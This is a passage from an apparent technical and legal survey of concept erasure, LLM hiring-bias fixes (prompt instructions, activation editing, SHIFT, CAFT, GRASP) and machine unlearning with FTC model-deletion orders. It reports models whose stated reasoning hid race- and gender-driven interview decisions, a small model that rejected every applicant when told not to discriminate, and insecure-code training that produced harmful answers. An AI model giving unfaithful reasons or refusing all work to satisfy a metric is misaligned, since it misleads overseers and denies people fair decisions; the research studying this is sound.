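LEACE passed both standard audits. In the first, a linear probe for the tube, trained on the data used to fit the eraser, scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. In the second, an attack on the representation scored 0.804, below the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still distinguish those with a tube from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.771.

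LEACE also made pneumothorax much harder to detect with a linear classifier, especially in treated patients. The AUROC for distinguishing pneumothorax images from images with neither pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614 when the pneumothorax patients had a tube, but only from 0.886 to 0.808 when they didn't. A recipient who trained a neural network could still detect pneumothorax almost as well as before, but LEACE doesn't protect the erased attribute from an attacker who does the same.

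Task-conditional erasure recovered about three quarters of what the linear classifier had lost, with the same conditional leakage as LEACE. An auditor who tested the representation alone would have preferred LEACE, because its 0.804 looks safer than the 0.857 for task-conditional erasure. The difference arises because task-conditional erasure leaves the diagnosis readable, along with whatever the diagnosis implies about treatment.

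The theorem does not explain most of the remaining leakage. It implies a leak that a linear attacker can use, but the linear attacker scored only 0.606 after LEACE. Part of that score came from fitting the eraser on other patients. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same representations they released, the linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. Task-conditional erasure reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. The rest of the 0.77 comes from nonlinear information, which neither eraser is designed to remove.

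Another method, orthogonalisation, made the leak worse. Other researchers had proposed it for chest X-rays. It predicts each representation from the patient's protected attributes and subtracts the prediction. After this edit, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, another medical model. The worked example suggests why. A representation that is 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise has no conditional leakage, but subtracting the overall difference of 0.77 from everyone with a tube produces the four leaky scores in the first table. Orthogonalisation can add information about the tube because it uses each patient's actual tube status, whereas LEACE cannot because it computes its edit from the representation alone.

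The medical evidence comes from a single pair of attributes, and images with a tube but no pneumothorax were rare. Each test set contained only 34, and the data for choosing between attackers contained between one and nine. Task-conditional erasure leaked slightly more than LEACE with BiomedCLIP (by 0.023) and with a general-purpose image model (by 0.025). The study did not test a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis.

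A broader test used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of facial attributes in which one was the task and the other was forbidden. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, depending on the image model, and this was again mostly nonlinear information. Task-conditional erasure helped only in strongly correlated pairs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the accuracy loss that arises when LEACE shifts one group's scores. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and for the weakest correlations the method did slightly worse, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one.

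### Removal guided by a probe

LEACE has to damage the task to meet its target. Methods that train a probe and delete what it uses can do more damage than necessary, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) explain in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume a very favourable case, in which some coordinates of the representation depend only on the forbidden attribute and predict it perfectly, and the others hold only task information. Even then, a probe for the attribute can use the task coordinates, although they cannot make it more accurate.

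The probe uses the task coordinates anyway if they help it classify the hardest examples. Training a linear classifier on separable data tends to widen its margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If task and attribute are correlated among those examples, giving some weight to the task coordinates widens the margin. Erasure then deletes a direction that lies partly along the task coordinates.

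Suppose the first number in a representation is the evidence for pneumothorax and the second the evidence for a tube, and the probe's weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of the ideal $(0,1)$. Two patients have equally clear collapsed lungs, one with a tube, $(1, 2)$, and one without, $(1,-2)$. Subtracting the part that the probe reads gives

$$(1,2)\mapsto(-0.32,\,0.24),\qquad (1,-2)\mapsto(1.6,\,-1.2).$$

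Before the edit, a classifier that uses only the first number gave these patients the same prediction. It now misses the collapsed lung in the patient with the tube, because the eraser has made its predictions depend on the forbidden attribute, which they didn't before.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help predict the label. A good erasure method should not affect the performance of such a classifier. In one task, the classifier had to recognise when two sentences contradict each other, and the researchers erased information about whether words such as "nobody" and "never" were present. Iterative nullspace projection reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

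Stopping erasure early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where the researchers could change the attribute in the text, they stopped erasing when accuracy began to drop. Changing the attribute then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before erasure. In these experiments, the researchers kept the classifier fixed and edited only the representations it received.

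These results also cast doubt on audits that erase an attribute to test whether a model uses it. Here accuracy fell although the classifier had not used the attribute, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that it had. Erasing random directions for comparison would not reveal the mistake, because random directions are unlikely to be correlated with the task.

In the same study, adversarial training made a classifier that had ignored the attribute start to use it, and in most of the datasets it barely reduced ordinary classifiers' reliance on the attribute. The adversary's accuracy cannot reliably guide training in such cases, because an encoder that uses the attribute and one that doesn't can leave the adversary equally accurate.

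### Protecting the task signal

A developer can instead specify which information the eraser should keep. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLINCE, an extension of LEACE that removes the covariance between the representation and the forbidden attribute but leaves the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged. Among all linear edits that do both, SPLINCE makes the smallest change.

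One test of SPLINCE used language models that complete sentences about people in various jobs. Some job titles are stereotypically male or female, such as "plumber" and "nurse", and others state the gender, such as "waiter" and "waitress". The goal was to erase the stereotype and keep the stated gender. In Llama 2 7B, each additional unit of male stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. SPLINCE reduced this factor to 0.79 and LEACE to 0.85. For stated gender, the factor was 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE strengthened the factual signal.

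SPLINCE loses its advantage over LEACE if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited representations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holsteg and colleagues prove that the two methods then lead to identical predictions. Both delete the same information and differ only in how they arrange the rest, and the new classifier can adapt to either arrangement. On the X-rays, the AUROCs of linear classifiers retrained after SPLINCE and after LEACE differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE helps more when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a large language model.

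SPLINCE is also subject to the conflict between the two kinds of erasure. It hides the attribute across the whole population but keeps a linear task signal by design. Whenever task and attribute correlate, it must therefore leave some linear information about the attribute within at least one task class.

That leakage can be very large. Pont and Garth measured how well linear probes recover an erased attribute, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They compared erasers only at settings where overall leakage was below 10, then trained separate probes within each task class. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, gender leakage within a profession was 99 before erasure and still 95 after LEACE. In photographs of birds, where the background was the forbidden attribute, leakage was 72 after LEACE. SPLINCE gave almost the same figures. Part of the difference from the X-ray results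 may be that these probes could use a different direction for each class, while the linear attacker on the X-rays had to use one direction for both diagnoses.

Pont and Garth's remedy is to separate the attribute from the task before applying LEACE. This reduced leakage within classes from 72 to 61 for the birds and from 33 to 10 in a set of online comments, but made no improvement for the surgeons and nurses.

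### Inferences that follow from the permitted answer

Task-conditional erasure rests on the assumption that a recipient who is allowed to know the diagnosis is also allowed to infer whatever it implies. Whether purpose limitation permits this is a legal question, and the answer determines which kind of erasure a hospital should use.

The main argument for permitting the inference is that nobody can disclose a diagnosis and withhold its implications. Stadler and colleagues accordingly treat fundamental leakage as the least that people must reveal to use a service. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that differential privacy similarly allows conclusions about a person that follow from statistics about the population. A ban would also achieve little in the X-ray case, because a recipient who has the diagnosis can still draw the inference. Erasing the tube from the whole population also made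 collapsed lungs harder to detect in treated patients.

But Stadler and colleagues warn that fundamental leakage, though unavoidable, can violate people's expectations and lead to discrimination. Someone who lets a service rate how attractive they look may not expect to reveal their gender, and companies rarely explain this. A company couldn't list everything an answer implies, but Stadler and colleagues suggest it could test for the most sensitive attributes and tell people the result.

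Whether an inference is a privacy risk also depends on what the attacker already knows about the population. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argue in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that treating inferences from population statistics as "science" rather than a privacy risk, as researchers often do, is reasonable only if the attacker already knows the population. In their experiment, attackers picked the 100 patients in Texas hospital records who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker with 5,000 other records to learn from was right about 62% of them without any model, and 64% with access to the weights of a model trained on the patients' data. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. The attacker had learned about the population from the model, and training the model with differential privacy did not prevent this. A regulator could therefore reasonably permit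 an inference that recipients can already make, but object to releasing a model that newly enables it.

The choice has greater consequences when a model makes decisions about people. Suppose applicants who have had a certain illness perform slightly worse in a job on average. If the law permits implied inferences, an employer's scores may be lower on average for these applicants, as long as the scores do not depend on illness among people who would perform equally well. If the law forbids them, the averages must be equal. Fairness researchers call the permissive standard equalised odds and the strict one demographic parity.

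The law could also let people know something but restrict how they use it. A clinic that receives a diagnosis for research might be allowed to know what it implies about treatment but not to use that knowledge to set insurance premiums. This fits the wording of purpose limitation fairly well, since the rule concerns the purposes for which people process data. But no eraser can enforce it, because the clinic draws the inference from information it is allowed to have.

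Permitting implied inferences would also give controllers a reason to choose tasks whose answers reveal the forbidden attribute. If the hospital declared its task to be detecting collapsed lungs already treated with a tube, the permitted answer would reveal nearly everything about the forbidden attribute. The ceiling would rise close to 1, and a release could disclose who had a tube with almost no conditional leakage. A regulator would therefore have to audit the choice of task label as well as conditional leakage.

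## Prompts and internal edits compared in language models

An employer who screens job applications with a language model can tell it in the prompt to ignore race and gender. An employer with access to the weights can instead edit the representations the model uses to compute its answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried both methods on the same résumés.

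### Instructions in a realistic prompt

One study used 111 real résumés of IT workers and changed only the name and pronouns, so that the same applicant appeared to be Black or White, and male or female. A model then decided whether to offer an interview. Any difference in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns.

Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited discrimination for and against disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The longest explained in three paragraphs that a screening system can favour one group even with good intentions.

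The instructions seemed to work in a bare prompt, where the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to almost 12 points in favour of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Wherever the added context produced a clear bias, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Mistral's gap was 13 points even with the longest instruction, which describes this problem.

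Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they deleted it. When the prompt asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, Gemini's average racial gap disappeared and GPT-4o's shrank to about 4 points. Gaps of roughly 5 to 8 points returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

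The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's name and pronouns. In one case, the stated reason for interviewing "Tamika Williams" was that twenty years of IT experience outweighed an unpolished résumé and a career in government. The stated reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, included its format and the government career. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions with automated tests, so an employer who monitors only the reasoning could easily miss the bias.

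### Other tests of instructions

Every prompt in the experiment included an instruction, so the results show how much bias remained but not how much each instruction removed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an instruction reduced bias. Five models scored Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10, and applicants with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than identical applicants with men's names. An instruction to disregard name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, reduced this gap by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

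Removing the name eliminated almost the whole gap. This had to happen because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, whereas real applicants leave other clues. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, had somewhat more success. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on decisions such as loans and visas, in English and Dutch. Their best instruction reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Neither a statement about diversity nor a request for reasons consistently reduced gender bias, though asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

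Small models can react even more erratically. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, told Gemma 2B not to discriminate, and its racial bias in hiring more than doubled. When they wrote that it was very important that race not influence the decision, the model rejected every applicant. Rejecting everyone treats all races equally, so the model would have passed a test that measured only bias.

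An instruction may therefore help, but an employer can find out only by testing it on the specific model, with the full prompt and for the specific job.

### Where the preference comes from

The direction of the bias has changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models, each on about 24,000 pairs of identical profiles, with no instruction against bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with typically White names by 2.1 points. Every later model either favoured those with typically Black names, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

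That is encouraging, but the prompts contained little more than a job title, a location and a short profile. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with sparse prompts, so GPT-5.4-mini might show more bias once an employer adds context.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) traces the preference to alignment training, in which developers train a model on curated examples to follow instructions and human norms. The study covered 29 models and 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each applicant's demographic attributes. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

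In ten pairs of models from before and after alignment, the training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the initial effects were tiny. Before alignment, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, and alignment raised the weight of qualifications by 235 to 352%. Much of the change therefore came from the models starting to decide systematically. Relative to qualifications, race and gender gained a little weight and disability lost some.

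The penalty for disability still matters for purpose limitation, because the GDPR gives special protection to health data, as well as to data on ethnic origin. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data may explain why models treat disability differently from race and gender. In the safety-related part of the data for Olmo 3, a model with fully open training data, examples that advocate equal standing for disabled people are 34% less common than similar examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race.

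### Moving activations to a midpoint

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Karvonen and Marks edit these vectors, called activations, using affine concept editing.

They begin with short artificial texts about hiring, lending and similar decisions, in which names signal race and gender. For race, they average the activations for each group at each layer, which gives two means, $r_+$ and $r_-$. They divide each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation $\sigma$, a step they call whitening, and rescale the result to length 1:

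$$u=\frac{(r_+-r_-)/\sigma}{\lVert (r_+-r_-)/\sigma\rVert}.$$

The vector $u$ is the model's race direction at that layer. They then calculate how far each group's mean lies along $u$ and take the midpoint:

$$b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big).$$

They find a direction and a midpoint for gender in the same way. When the model later reads a résumé, the software replaces each activation $v$, at every token and every layer, with

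$$v'=v-\sum_{d\,\in\,\{\text{race, gender}\}}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d.$$

This edit moves the activation to the neutral midpoint along each direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting the component along each direction to zero is simpler, and it worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### From names to colleges

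Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the edit works against a proxy for race. They anonymised the résumés and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network for technology. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students. All four have broadly comparable standing. Howard and Georgetown are in the same city, as are Morehouse and Emory.

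The table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended an interview for Black applicants, or for members of the Black colleges' networks. A negative number means the model favoured the White group. All figures are averages over the four instructions, with Meta's company description in the prompt. The last column gives the points lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

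| Model | Names, instructions only | Names, with edit | Colleges, instructions only | Colleges, with edit | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With a description of General Motors and the top-10% rule, the edit also reduced average racial gaps from 2.5–5.7 points to 0.6 points or less. Karvonen and Marks summarise the remaining bias as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

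The college results are the most important for purpose limitation. The researchers computed the race direction from names and gave the software no information about colleges. If the models had processed colleges completely separately from names, an edit derived from names should have made little difference. The result suggests that these models convert both kinds of clue into something like a shared estimate of race, which the edit then neutralises. If so, an employer could block some proxies without listing them.

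Other explanations are possible. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region, and the direction may have picked up associations with social class that names can carry. They regard the success of the race edit as their best evidence that race caused the gap. Their inference is reasonable, but it is based on four colleges and one added line.

Anonymised résumés still contain many clues to ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 résumés for the Singapore job market, changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations sometimes seemed to increase the bias. An edit fitted to American names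 might not neutralise these signals. The preference for men is also the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found.

### What the edit leaves in place

The 2.5% limit applies to averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and members of the White colleges' networks by 4.5 points under another.

The edit also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient, raising its overall interview rate under the Meta prompt from 53.5% to 67.0%. Before the edit, the model recommended about 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterward, it recommended about 67% of both groups. Correcting the bias could have brought both groups to a rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit must have changed something else in how the model judges applicants. This result doesn't fit Karvonen and Marks's explanation, which attributes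 such changes mainly to the correction of bias.

It does not remove all linear information about race either. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the group means are $(3,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The race direction is then proportional to $(2,1)$, and the edit moves the means to

$$(3,2)\mapsto(2.4,\,1.7),\qquad (2,1)\mapsto(2.6,\,1.3).$$

The two groups' means now lie equally far along the race direction but still differ in other directions, so a new linear probe could distinguish the groups. LEACE would have made the means equal. Karvonen and Marks aim only to stop race from affecting decisions, not to erase it from the model. Purpose limitation mainly restricts use, so measuring decisions makes sense. But without a guarantee about the information itself, an employer needs to test each proxy separately.

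The study covers only two racial groups and two genders. The edit requires access to the model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on its provider to apply the edit.

### Race directions that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan had less success with an internal edit. They gave Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B invented applications for university places and jobs, with names typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White Americans. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much decisions about equally qualified applicants vary by race.

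They searched for a race subspace, a set of directions that carries the race inferred from the name. For two applicants $s$ and $t$, they took the activations $H(s)$ and $H(t)$ at the end of the prompt and combined them:

$$H'(t)=P_R^{\perp}H(t)+P_R\,H(s).$$

Here $P_R$ picks out the part of an activation inside the subspace $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ picks out the rest. $R$ was trained so that the model's decision after this swap matched its decision when applicant $t$ had applicant $s$'s name. In Gemma, the two decisions agreed in up to 85% of cases. The subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained much besides race.

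Replacing everyone's race component with the average reduced Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Deleting the component worked better in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject all applicants.

The subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring decisions, from 7.3 to 2.7. It failed when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profile as a bulleted list, with acceptance rates falling from around 40% to about 5% or less for every race. When the profile explicitly stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias substantially, but replacing the entire activation with an average worked almost as well. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

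Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and took their directions from artificial texts to test whether the directions would transfer to real résumés. Their models were four to thirteen times larger than Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3B. They also used one direction per attribute instead of hundreds, and edited every layer instead of one. Any of these differences could explain why their edit transferred better. A developer can't assume that a race direction found with one prompt will work with another.

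### Removing gender features by hand

Both of these edits require examples labelled by race or gender, and those labels must not coincide with the task labels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT for data where the two coincide. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so an eraser that removed the difference between men and women would also remove the difference between professors and nurses.

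SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a meaning people can recognise. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and found 67 important ones. They looked at the texts that activated each of these most strongly to decide whether it was relevant to the profession. They removed the 55 they considered irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data without those features.

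The test biographies included equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table gives percentages. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50 means no relationship.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
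| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retrained classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, without anyone having to label biographies by gender. The method also lets people find proxies they had not thought of, if they recognise them in the list of features. As in Datta and colleagues' repair of decision trees, people have to judge what is relevant. That may be easy for words associated with women, but a feature for employment gaps could reflect both illness and work experience.

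The experiment used Pythia-70M, a tiny language model, and only two professions. The autoencoders also left 1 to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part for traces of gender.

### Blocking a direction during training

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which edits an existing model's activations while a developer trains it for a new task. People first identify the direction that represents an unwanted concept. The software then removes that direction throughout training, so the model can't improve at the task by using it.

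*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with the paper's own method in a case that does not involve personal attributes. Training a coding model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary training, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers were harmful, and it scored 93.9 on the coding task. One version of CAFT reduced the harmful answers to 0.5% but lowered the task score to 84.8. Another reduced them to 2.4% and lowered the score to 87.3.

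Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT removes a concept even where the model has a legitimate use for it. Their alternative, GRASP, leaves the activations unchanged and restricts how training can alter the weights. They first train the model normally and find the strongest pattern in how each weight matrix changed, described by an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. They then start again and remove that pattern from every gradient $g$:

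$$g \;\leftarrow\; g-\langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}.$$

This eliminated the harmful answers and kept the task score at 92.3. In a second experiment, they trained a small model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly written by right-leaning users. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary training, but only to 0.40 with GRASP.

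GRASP prevents a model from learning a new dependence on a concept but preserves any existing one, which can be a disadvantage for purpose limitation. If an employer starts with a general-purpose model that already uses race when it judges applicants, training it further with GRASP would preserve that dependence. CAFT's cruder approach would suit the employer better, even with some loss of accuracy.

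Blocking a direction can also fail if training continues for long enough. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried their restriction with a direction found from labelled examples. Harmful answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two, because the model had learned to use other directions for the same purpose. If past hiring decisions correlate with race, training a model on them would similarly reward it for using race through directions that weren't blocked.

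## Unlearning data collected for another purpose

Erasing race or illness from a model's representations does not resolve the complaint that the company should never have trained on the data. Regulators have sometimes responded to such complaints by ordering the company to delete the whole model. Unlearning would be a cheaper remedy. The company changes the trained model to resemble one trained without the disputed data, while keeping what the model learned from lawfully used data.

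### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had illegally collected data about Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

The case of Everalbum, a photo app developer, is closer to purpose limitation. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to apply face recognition only if users switched it on, but had switched it on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The company also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

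In 2022, the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app Kurbo had collected data from children without their parents' permission. WW had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained algorithms on the data, so there may have been no such algorithms to destroy.

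The FTC now seems less keen on the remedy. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid without requiring any deletion. OkCupid had given users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote an FTC commissioner as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them anyway, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them.

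By contrast, South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC, ordered Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model that estimated whether customers had enough money to pay for their purchases in Apple's App Store. The payment company Kakao Pay had supplied data on about 16 million users to build the model, without their consent. In June 2026, a Seoul court dismissed Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*.

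Deleting a model reliably stops it from inferring anything about anyone, but also destroys everything else it learned. Alipay lost a single scoring model, but a company that had mixed a few thousand wrongly used records into a large general-purpose model would lose far more, and a regulator might hesitate to ask for that. If unlearning took little effort, enforcement would be easier in such cases. Companies would also have a weaker claim to an exemption in the May draft of the EU's Digital Omnibus, under which they need not erase leftover sensitive data if the effort is manifestly disproportionate.

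### The model the company should have trained

Researchers judge unlearning by comparison with a model trained from scratch without the disputed records. Let $D$ be the full training set, $S$ the records to remove (the *forget set*) and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the comparison is between probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard definition. An unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ must satisfy, for every set $R$ of possible models,

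$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality with $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the method is exact, and nobody can tell its result from a retrained model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

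Retraining from scratch removes data exactly but takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues' sharded training, known as SISA, reduces the computation by planning for deletion in advance. The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To remove one person's record, the developer retrains only the model whose part contains it, which is a twentieth of the work. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the work further, because the developer can restart from the last copy saved before that model trained on the record.

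Sharding saves almost no retraining when many records must be removed. If the developer divided the data among the parts at random, removing 20 records affects 64% of the models on average, and removing 100 affects 99%. Complaints about purpose usually concern a whole dataset, such as all of a hospital's recordings, so random sharding would help very little. The developer could instead put each source of data in its own part, and then unlearn a source by removing its module. The drawback of any sharding is that each model learns from less data.

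Certified removal avoids retraining but still satisfies the inequality. The developer calculates how removing the records would change the weights, applies that change, and relies on random noise to hide the small remaining error. Guo and colleagues did this for linear classifiers in 2020. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, note that such certificates assume training has a unique best solution, or at least settles into a unique distribution of solutions, an assumption that may limit their use for complex models.

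Differential privacy also provides a guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained with it already meets the definition of unlearning for one deleted record, so the developer doesn't need to change it. For $k$ records, the standard bound grows to $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ rises from 1.105 for one patient to about 22,000 for 100 patients, which guarantees practically nothing.

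A model can meet the definition of unlearning for a single record without being changed. Suppose a hospital trained its depression detector with differential privacy and one patient later withdraws consent. The existing detector already counts as having unlearned that patient's recording, even though it detects depression exactly as well as before.

### Approximate methods

For large neural networks, developers mostly use methods without a guarantee. One such method, *gradient ascent*, adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to reduce the error on each example. Running gradient ascent for too long damages the rest of the model.

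*Random-label* unlearning gives each record in the forget set a wrong answer $\tilde{y}$, chosen at random, and trains the model on it. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the loss as

$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\ell\big(f(x),\tilde{y}\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell\big(f(x),y\big),$$

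where $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retained data. The second term keeps the model accurate on everything else. A third option is to fine-tune the model on the retained data alone, in the hope that it gradually loses what it learned from the rest.

Some methods remove the influence of one column of the training data instead of one person's records. Warnecke and colleagues' 2023 method for unlearning features and labels estimates how the model's weights would differ if the training data had contained corrected values, then adjusts the weights to match. An insurer could use it on a model that was wrongly trained on customers' sex.

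The car insurance example shows what perfect unlearning would do. A model trained on each driver's sex gives no weight to the type of car, while one retrained without that data uses the type of car as a proxy for sex. Perfect unlearning has to reproduce the retrained model, so it would introduce a proxy that the original did not use and raise the price for a woman with a type A car from 500 to 900.

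Removing data that measure a risk directly can make proxies for that risk useful again. If an insurer had to unlearn its braking data because it had collected them for another purpose, features that reveal sex would again become useful as a proxy for careful driving.

### Removing records or removing a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular records, and keeping "unlearning" for removing the concept or behaviour that those records illustrate. Their example is a model that classifies shapes and has to forget one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model no longer recognises the star, because it had seen few other stars, but it still recognises both circles, because the retained data contain plenty of other circles.

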